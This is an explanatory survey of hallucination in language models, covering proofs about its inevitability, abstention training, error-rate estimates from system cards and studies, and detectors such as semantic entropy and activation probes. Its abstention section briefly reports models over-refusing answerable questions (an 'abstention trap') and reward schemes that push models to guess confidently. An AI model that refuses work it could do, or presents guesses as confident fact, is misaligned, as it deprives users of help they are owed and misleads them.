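### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof relies on a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

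If we number a set of language models and all possible questions, we can define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

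"Hallucination is Inevitable", by Xu and colleagues, proves that for any model there is some set of facts on which it fails. But the proof constructs those facts to make the models fail, and it gives no reason to think that models must also fail on ordinary facts such as birthdays or boiling points. Xu and colleagues also accept that the theorem does not cover models that draw on outside sources such as search engines and databases.

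OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. To show this, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is useless for most questions. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination.

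Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating" and treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task, although a model that responds this way is being unhelpful without stating anything false.

Even in theory, a program may have to abstain on some answerable questions to avoid ever being wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers programs that may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, no program that always responds can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, so a program that is never wrong must abstain on some of these statements. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not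 predict how often real models hallucinate. It also does not apply to a finite list of birthdays, which a program could store.

An infinite number of errors can also be too rare to matter. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. For example, suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and the rest wrongly makes infinitely many different errors, but fewer than one user in a million would see one.

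Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from a limit on what computers can compute. This seems right for ordinary factual questions. However, their result requires sufficient data, and by the singleton argument, real training text probably lacks many of the facts people ask about. When asked about those missing facts, a model without search can avoid errors only by abstaining.

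### Training models to abstain

Several research groups have trained models to abstain more often. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for questions with a checkable answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing, as the tests do.

One remedy is to give the model a reward r for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds r. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule on a different scale. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing r directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and data sets.

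*Honesty over Accuracy* instead penalised wrong answers while training Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Versions trained with larger penalties made fewer errors and were right more often when they answered. Each version did best when the test's penalty was close to the one used in training, so a developer has to choose a level of caution in advance. These results come from logic puzzles, though, and a model may find it easier to recognise a hard puzzle than a gap in its factual knowledge.

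*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) shows how much accuracy a model that searches for its answers can lose by abstaining. In one experiment, the model learned from example sessions, some of which ended in a refusal. The table gives averages over three tests, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| Refusals among the training examples | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
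| 0% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 10.7% | 38.8% |

The first step removed about 10 points of errors and lowered accuracy by only half a point. Adding more refusals to the examples helped little or no further, and about four in ten of the answers the model still gave were wrong. Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for refusing had a worse trade-off, since a larger reward made answers more reliable but greatly reduced the number of correct ones.

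Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model learns early in training that abstaining is safe and stops attempting questions it could answer. Accuracy fell sharply early on with a simple three-way reward for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. KARL's own method adjusts the reward to the limits of the model's knowledge. After training on 19,200 questions from NQ, a general-knowledge data set, Llama 3.1 8B had a hallucination rate 38.6% lower than when the researchers only prompted it, and Qwen2.5 7B had one 20.3% lower. Accuracy rose by 4.0% and 3.3%, and performance on separate reasoning tests did not get worse.

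These results support the claim that rewards affect how often models guess. They do not show that popular tests caused the guessing in commercial models, because developers could have had other reasons to favour confident answers. Kalai and colleagues offer a theoretical argument on that point but no experiment.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a largely favourable review, raises this problem with a variation on a well-known riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "He is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. In the variation, the mother dies, so the surgeon is the father. Models that had seen the original many times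 gave strange answers to the variation, such as that the surgeon was the boy's other mother.

A model that makes this mistake has no obvious reason to abstain, because the question looks familiar. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 100 such questions but gets only 60 right. If it is told to answer only when more than 90% confident, it will still answer them all. With one point for each correct answer and a nine-point penalty for each wrong one, it will score −300. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as a separate source of error, which better scoring would not remove. HalluHard's short-question experiment supports the same point, since models recognised invented items more easily than they admitted ignorance about obscure real ones.

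Scoring answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" also works better for short answers than for long ones. A model writing a biography can abstain on a single date by leaving it out, and a biography with one false date does less harm than one with ten. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats both of those biographies simply as errors.

The Algorithmic Bridge also doubts that AI companies will adopt tests that make their products look worse. Artificial Analysis, however, includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall index, with twice as much weight on accuracy. With those weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's scores would gain from an extra guess only if it were more than about 58% confident in the answer, whereas a test of accuracy alone would reward any guess.

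Users may discourage abstaining more than test makers do. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) in which many people preferred a false answer, given confidently or without a warning, to an admission of ignorance. Developers often use people's ratings of responses in post-training, so this preference could lead models to guess even if every test penalised guessing.

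## Estimating the error rate in real use

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published two error rates for gpt-5-thinking. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly without search. A chart published with the system card shows that 4.5% of the model's factual claims were wrong on typical ChatGPT prompts, with search available. The lower figure is closer to what a ChatGPT user experiences, but it is much harder to measure.

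### Why benchmark rates do not transfer

Test makers choose hard questions, but real users also ask easy ones, such as the boiling point of water. ChatGPT has search on by default, which lowers the error rate, but many users want long answers, which raise it.

Differences between models on a benchmark don't reliably carry over to real use either. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 40%, compared with 46% for its predecessor, o3. On ChatGPT prompts, its share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's.

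A rate for real use has to weight each kind of question by how often people ask it:

overall error rate = sum of (share of traffic × error rate) over all kinds of question

All the figures in the next table are invented.

| Kind of question | Share of answers | Answers with an error | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Recent events, with search | 25% | 4% | 1.0 points |
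| Specialist facts, from memory | 10% | 25% | 2.5 points |
| Long specialist answers with citations | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| All | 100% | 6.1% | 6.1 points |

This model would get 25% of answers wrong on a benchmark of specialist facts, about four times the error rate that its users experience. The two specialist categories make up 15% of the answers but account for almost three quarters of the errors. If specialist facts rose to 30% of traffic and everyday facts fell to 40%, the overall error rate would rise to 10.9% without any change in the model.

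Filling in such a table with benchmark results would still overestimate the error rate, because test makers tend to pick harder questions within each category than users ask. The error rates therefore have to come from real traffic too.

### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer them with browsing on. A judge model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. The table's last column is calculated from the others, assuming OpenAI pooled all the claims before working out the percentages.

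| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | ≈0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | ≈1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | ≈0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | ≈1.0 |

The 4.8% figure for gpt-5-thinking leaves out responses with only minor errors. The model made about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses, so up to 34% of responses could contain an error. The real share is probably well below that, because errors tend to occur together in the same response.

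The faster gpt-5-main, which handled most ChatGPT questions at launch, had about twice the error rate of gpt-5-thinking on both measures. The average ChatGPT user in August 2025 therefore probably saw more errors than the figures for gpt-5-thinking suggest.

To check the judge, OpenAI had people assess the extracted claims independently, and their assessments matched the judge's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find real errors that the people had missed. This is plausible because the judge can search the web, but OpenAI was assessing its own grader.

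The 75% agreement rate is also hard to apply to the 4.5%. If the judge flagged 4.5% of a set of claims and people flagged no more than that, they could disagree on at most 9% of the claims, not 25%. The check therefore probably included a much larger share of disputed claims than gpt-5-thinking's typical output does. We can't tell from the agreement rate how often the judge is wrong about ordinary claims.

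At such a low rate, even a fairly accurate judge can be far off. For example, if it marked 3% of correct claims as false and caught 90% of false ones, the true rate would be about 1.7%. The large gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is more reliable than either model's exact rate, provided the judge's error rates were similar for both models.

The results apply to ChatGPT with browsing on. OpenAI notes that many developers who use its models through its API do not give them a browsing tool. People who use those developers' products should expect more errors.

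### What later system cards measured

OpenAI's later cards are less useful for estimating an everyday error rate, because most of them use prompts selected for their difficulty.

| Model | Prompts | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations | Similar to or slightly better than its predecessors |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Compared with GPT-5.4, claims 23% more likely to be correct, and 3% fewer responses with an error |
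| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on flagged ones |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and uses a method similar to the August card's. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. On HalluHard, which has harder questions and stricter checks, the same model's rate for legal claims with search was about 36%.

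The December and August cards are not directly comparable. According to the website Aigazine, the December charts show errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses for the older GPT-5 Thinking. The August chart showed errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for nominally the same older model. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grading or the model itself between the two cards, so comparing 4.5% in August with 0.8% in December would greatly overstate the progress.

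Turning browsing off seems to raise the rate considerably. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) cites a Mashable report that GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, compared with 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and that the rate dropped with browsing. This evidence is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the percentages count claims or responses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used only ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and warns that these are not representative of normal traffic. Factual accuracy improved by 23% from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 when measured per claim, but by only 3% per response, because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each response. If the 23% means that the share of false claims fell by 23%, about a quarter more claims per response would be enough to reduce the improvement per response to 3%, as long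 as errors are fairly rare.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) added two more sets of prompts, one resembling fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and one made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI says it selected all three sets to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate, and that the results do not reflect how common errors are in ChatGPT. The Verge (2026) reported the reductions of 52.5% and 37.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, repeats the warning.

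Flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is, because they include questions that older models got wrong but leave out those that older models got right and the new one would get wrong. If two equally accurate models made different mistakes, the one whose mistakes were used to choose the test questions would score lower. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since GPT-5.5 Instant improved even more on the high-stakes prompts, which OpenAI did not select from flagged conversations.

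A percentage reduction doesn't give the error rate unless the starting rate is known. A 60% reduction could take the error rate from 20% to 8% or from 2% to 0.8%. Users of GPT-5.6 Sol can reasonably expect fewer errors than with GPT-5.5 Instant, but they can't tell from the reduction how many remain.

### Errors in 400 real conversations

Independent researchers rarely have access to a company's traffic, but some chatbot conversations are public. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, at the University of Hamburg, used them to build a data set called AuthenHallu. Their 2025 paper, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, reports that 163 of 400 conversations, or 40.8%, contained a hallucination.

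The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million exchanges between people and various models from April to August 2023. The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two responses. They removed toxic material, duplicates, conversations with redacted names, and very short or very long questions, which left about 48,000 conversations. They then used software to group similar questions and dropped the groups about stories and computer code, because responses to those questions are hard to judge objectively.

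About 25,600 conversations remained, in 24 groups. The researchers sampled 400 conversations, drawing from each group in proportion to its size and choosing those closest to its centre. This gives a good spread of topics but favours typical questions over unusual ones, so the sample is not random even within the remaining conversations.

Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One annotator labelled the other 200 alone. The three annotators had moderate agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination, with a kappa of 0.591. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

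Not all of these hallucinations contain false statements about the world. The researchers found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) and divided them into three kinds:

- 157 conflicted with facts. One response denied that an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object gains when lifted to that height.
- 85 conflicted with the user's request. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug instead.
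- 9 conflicted with the rest of the response or conversation, such as inconsistent steps in a calculation.

Hallucinations appeared in 31.4% of responses, but only the 157 responses with factual conflicts, or 19.6%, clearly contained a factual error. The responses came from 25 models dating from 2023 or earlier, so neither figure is a good estimate for a current chatbot. The rates by topic may still show where errors concentrate. In both mathematics and questions about dates and times, 60% of conversations or responses contained a hallucination, about twice the overall rate.

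Errors tended to occur together in the same conversation. It follows from the totals that 88 conversations had a hallucination in both responses and 75 in only one. If the errors had been independent, about 53% of conversations would have contained at least one, instead of 40.8%. Because of this clustering, the 800 responses estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 510 independent ones would.

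Ren and colleagues also asked six open-weight models to find the hallucinations, without examples, extra training or search. The table shows four of these models. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and precision (the share of flags that were right).

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 28% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 17% | 63% |
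| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 16% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 8% | 62% |

Even the best detector missed 28% of the hallucinations, and nearly half of its flags were wrong. Combining detectors by majority vote did not beat Qwen3 32B alone on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so a vote could not correct them. Showing a detector the first question and response before it judged the second helped Qwen3 32B slightly but made most of the others worse.

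Part of the problem may lie in the labels, since even trained annotators disagreed about them. The annotators' average F1 was 74% when they were scored against one another in the same way, compared with 64% for Qwen3 32B. The test also included no frontier model and no detector that could look up facts, so it shows only the limits of asking a fairly small open model to spot errors by itself.

### News and civic questions

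Fact-checkers and broadcasters have graded chatbot answers by hand on subjects they know well. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first report of its AI benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

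Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. The most serious errors occurred when some chatbots presented outdated rules and figures as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the answer may be wrong for the person asking even if it is right for most users. The staff also found that chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently and that, in a few cases, answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent.

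Asking the questions daily reveals errors that come and go, which a single test would catch or miss by luck. But it does not make a set of 22 questions representative. Ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, yet a chatbot that got just one question wrong every day would have an error rate of 4.5%. With a different set of 22 questions, the rate could easily be zero or 9%.

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including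 invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

The 20% is better than the 45% for comparison with other error rates, because an answer with a sourcing problem can still be true. It is about four times the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking responses that had a major error, but the two studies used different models, questions and graders. News is also harder than many subjects because the right answer can change overnight.

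### Why incident counts give no rate

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. Judges in many countries have since found invented cases in other filings. These incidents show that the errors do real harm, but we can't tell from them how often the errors happen, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a language model.

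Suppose courts found 500 such filings in a year. That would be 0.5% of the filings for which lawyers used models if there were 100,000 of them, but 0.025% if there were two million. The number of known incidents could also rise because more lawyers used the models, even if the models had become more accurate.

The count is also incomplete, because lawyers catch some invented cases before filing and judges and opponents miss others. An invented case is relatively easy to expose because it does not appear in legal databases, but a misreported ruling from a real case may go unnoticed unless someone reads the case. A list of incidents therefore over-represents errors that are easy to prove and serious enough to report.

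User complaints miss the errors that users don't notice. They are useful for finding types of failure and checking whether a new model repeats them, but the share of conversations that users flag is not an error rate.

### How an operator could measure its own rate

Unlike outsiders, a company that runs a chatbot for customers or staff has a record of all the chatbot's answers. The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to have experts check a random sample of all the factual answers from a fixed period, including those nobody complained about. If experts find 20 errors in 400 answers, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%.

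The experts need access to sources and enough time to check them, especially for long answers. Two experts should label at least part of the sample independently, because the AuthenHallu annotators often disagreed despite their training. The experts should record their own verdicts before seeing the monitor's. It then makes sense to show them any evidence the monitor found, since OpenAI's reviewers apparently missed errors that its judge caught.

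Random sampling wastes much of the experts' time when errors are rare. If a monitor flags suspicious answers, the company can label a larger share of those and then weight the results. In this invented example, a company with 100,000 answers in a month labels 300 flagged answers and 300 unflagged ones.

| Group | Answers in the month | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
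| Flagged | 10,000 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 1,800 |
| All | 100,000 | 600 | 96 | 4,800 (4.8%) |

The estimated error rate is 4.8%, with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. Flagged answers make up half of the labelled sample but only a tenth of the traffic, so the estimate weights each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents, which is about 33 in the flagged group and 300 in the other. Without weighting, the error rate would appear to be 96 out of 600, or 16%.

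A simple random sample of 600 answers would have a margin of about 1.7 points, so including extra flagged answers in the sample improves the overall estimate only a little. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where six errors in the sample are scaled up to an estimated 1,800. Labelling 160 flagged and 440 unflagged answers would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points.

The monitor's estimated recall in this example is also about 63%, since 3,000 of the 4,800 errors are in the flagged group. That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on six errors found among 300 unflagged answers. The true error rate in that group could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so recall could be between about 44% and 78%. A company that checked only flagged answers could not estimate recall at all.

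If the sample includes several answers from the same conversation, the margins of error have to be wider, because errors cluster. The easiest solution is to take one answer from each sampled conversation and weight it by the number of answers in that conversation. A company can also have a judge model grade a much larger sample, as long as experts check enough of its verdicts to correct for its mistakes.

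Before switching models, a company can estimate the new model's error rate on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a suitable method, although OpenAI used it to measure prohibited content and deception, not factual errors. OpenAI took representative conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final response to each, and labelled the new responses automatically.

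This method is biased because users' questions change over time and because it is hard to recreate everything the original model could see, such as search results from that day. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking regenerate its own responses, the measured rates differed from those in its real traffic. Removing personal details from conversations may also have caused some correct facts to be flagged as fabricated, perhaps because a correct name looks invented once its source is gone. A company can estimate the size of these biases by also regenerating answers with its current model and comparing the error rate with the one it measured in live use.

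## Detecting errors from the model's own signals

Experts can estimate how many of a chatbot's answers are wrong by checking a sample, but finding the wrong answers among the rest requires a monitor. The cheapest monitors to run use only signals from the answering model, without looking anything up. In one of the most thorough tests on long answers, the best such monitor caught about 72% of invented names, dates and citations while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones.

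### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score. Researchers usually summarise how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every wrong answer above every right one has 1.

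Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three right answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. These answers form nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.2 scores higher than one. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67.

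AUROC covers every possible cut-off, but an operator has to pick one, usually based on how many false alarms users or reviewers will tolerate. Recall at that false alarm rate is therefore more useful, and AUROC doesn't reliably predict it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Both had an AUROC of 0.71, but at a false alarm rate of 10%, one caught 30% of the invented details and the other 39%. On mathematics problems, a detector with a slightly higher AUROC than another (0.875 against 0.864) caught fewer errors (65% against 69%).

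AUROC also doesn't reflect how common errors are. If a detector catches 72% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones, 83% of the answers it flags are wrong when the model's error rate is 40%, but only 13% are when the error rate is 2%.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. If the chosen token had a low probability, or if the probability was spread over many candidates (high entropy), the model was in some sense uncertain. Perplexity measures this uncertainty over a whole answer. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of about 1.4. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the signal takes almost no extra computation.

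Detecting errors from the model's own signals can work well on short answers. Obeso and colleagues tested token entropy on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, and it caught 86% of the wrong ones at a 10% false alarm rate. On the same model's long answers, it caught 29% of the invented details.

One weakness of token probabilities is that they measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put about half of its probability on tokens that begin one of the cathedral's names, but split it between "Saint", "St" and others, so the most likely single token, at 31%, was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. If the model had split its probability only between "Saint" and "St", it would have looked uncertain too, although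 either choice would have been right.

Yeom and colleagues also examined 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5 9B. Entropy peaked where the model committed to an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Around that point, the probability of the chosen token had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing.

### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is, which anyone can do with any chatbot. But the confidence it states is generated text, just like its answer, and training that favours confident answers may inflate it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call such self-reports "often unreliable", citing two studies from 2024.

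A model's stated confidence can also be too coarse to use. If it is 95% for nearly every answer, no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A related approach is to ask a model to judge a finished answer, but the open-weight models tested this way on the AuthenHallu conversations missed many errors.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one person's birthday three times and got three different dates. A monitor could have caught that error without having the right date, because a model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time.

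Semantic entropy turns this idea into a score. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, often ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group, while "Paris" and "somewhere in France" do not. Another language model usually makes this decision.
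3. Work out each group's share of the answers, p. Some versions weight the answers by their probabilities instead of counting them.
4. Calculate −Σ p ln p, the sum over all groups of p times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed.

If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
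|---|---|
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| All ten agree | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor would flag the 6–3–1 split. The flag is a false alarm if the group of six is right and the user sees an answer from it. If all ten answers agree on a falsehood, the score is zero, and the monitor misses the error unless its cut-off flags every answer. Farquhar and colleagues recognised this limit in their *Nature* paper, which, as Yeom and colleagues point out, treats confidently wrong answers as a separate problem from the arbitrary, changeable errors that semantic entropy targets.

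Grouping answers by meaning solves the problem of "Saint" and "St", but it does not always improve detection. In Obeso and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, at a 10% false alarm rate, semantic entropy caught 75% of Llama 8B's wrong answers, while token entropy, which needs only one answer, caught 86%. For the 70B model, both caught 55%. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

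Long answers are harder to check because each contains many claims, and different samples may cover different claims. Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long answers, and it caught 27% of invented details for the 8B model and 39% for the 70B model.

Errors that follow other errors may be especially hard to catch. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When several unsupported claims came in a row, the later ones had, on average, 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first. These later claims made up about four fifths of the unsupported claims measured. The averages are not enough to work out what share of the errors a monitor would catch, because a lower entropy cut-off might still separate these claims from true ones.

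Ricco and colleagues measured agreement differently, by converting their 150 answers to each question into points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The right answers clustered more tightly than the wrong ones. After labelling 30 to 50 answers to a question, they could classify the rest as right or wrong with an F1 score above 90%. The method is useful for studying errors but not for monitoring a chatbot, because someone who has labelled 30 answers to a question already knows the right one.

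### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token, its activations. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the list has about 4,000 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from these numbers whether the model is making an error. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

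probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the model already computes h, a trained probe adds very little computation and can flag a token as soon as it appears.

Producing the labelled examples takes the most work. Obeso and colleagues asked five open-weight models for long answers on many topics, including biographies, citations and court cases. They requested as many specific details as possible, which encourages models to make things up. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar details, searched the web for each, and labelled it as supported or not. Details with too little evidence either way counted as hallucinated. Together with some short trivia answers, this produced about 25,000 labelled responses.

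They trained linear probes, which left the model unchanged, and probes trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model. The adapters make errors easier to detect but can change what the model writes. Each detail's score was the highest score among its tokens.

The table compares the signals on the same answers. Recall is at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Test | Signal | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Recall, 8B | AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B | Recall, 70B |
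|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (LongFact) | Token entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| | Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| | LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | Token entropy | 0.67 | 25% | 0.65 | 24% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 24% | 0.60 | 26% |
| | Linear probe | 0.86 | 58% | 0.87 | 65% |
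| | LoRA probe | 0.90 | 68% | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short answers (TriviaQA) | Token entropy | 0.94 | 86% | 0.84 | 55% |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 75% | 0.81 | 55% |
| | Linear probe | 0.92 | 76% | 0.95 | 86% |
| | LoRA probe | 0.97 | 91% | 0.98 | 95% |

On long answers, the linear probe caught about twice as many invented details as either measure of uncertainty, and sometimes more. But the false alarm rate applies to each detail, so false alarms add up. In an answer with 50 details, 10 of them invented, the 70B model's LoRA probe would catch about seven of the invented details, miss about three, and wrongly flag about four of the 40 real ones.

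A probe can also make a model abstain. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer SimpleQA questions, and replaced the answer with an abstention as soon as the probe's score for any token passed a cut-off. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised accuracy on the attempted questions, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for real products.

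Their probes are also limited because they target invented details, and a false claim can connect two real ones, such as a scientist and a university where she never worked. The labelling sometimes caught such errors by marking a whole phrase, but the method was not designed for them.

Claude's labels are uncertain, and a human checker agreed with them on 84% of 50 details. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. If those rates also held for the test answers, and a fifth of the details were invented, 44% of the details labelled as hallucinated would be real. Measured against those labels, a perfect detector would have a recall of only 56%. The probes scored higher, so either the labels were more accurate on the test answers, invention was more common, or the probes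 learned to repeat some of Claude's mistakes.

### Higher scores in 2026

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for a linear probe across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three data sets. The probe matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Averaging probes from five layers raised the figure to 0.954.

Lee and colleagues also show why such a simple method works. They subtracted the average activations for factual texts from the average for hallucinated ones to get a single direction in activation space. Scoring each text by its position along that direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed the direction from the data, the AUROC fell to 0.499, no better than chance.

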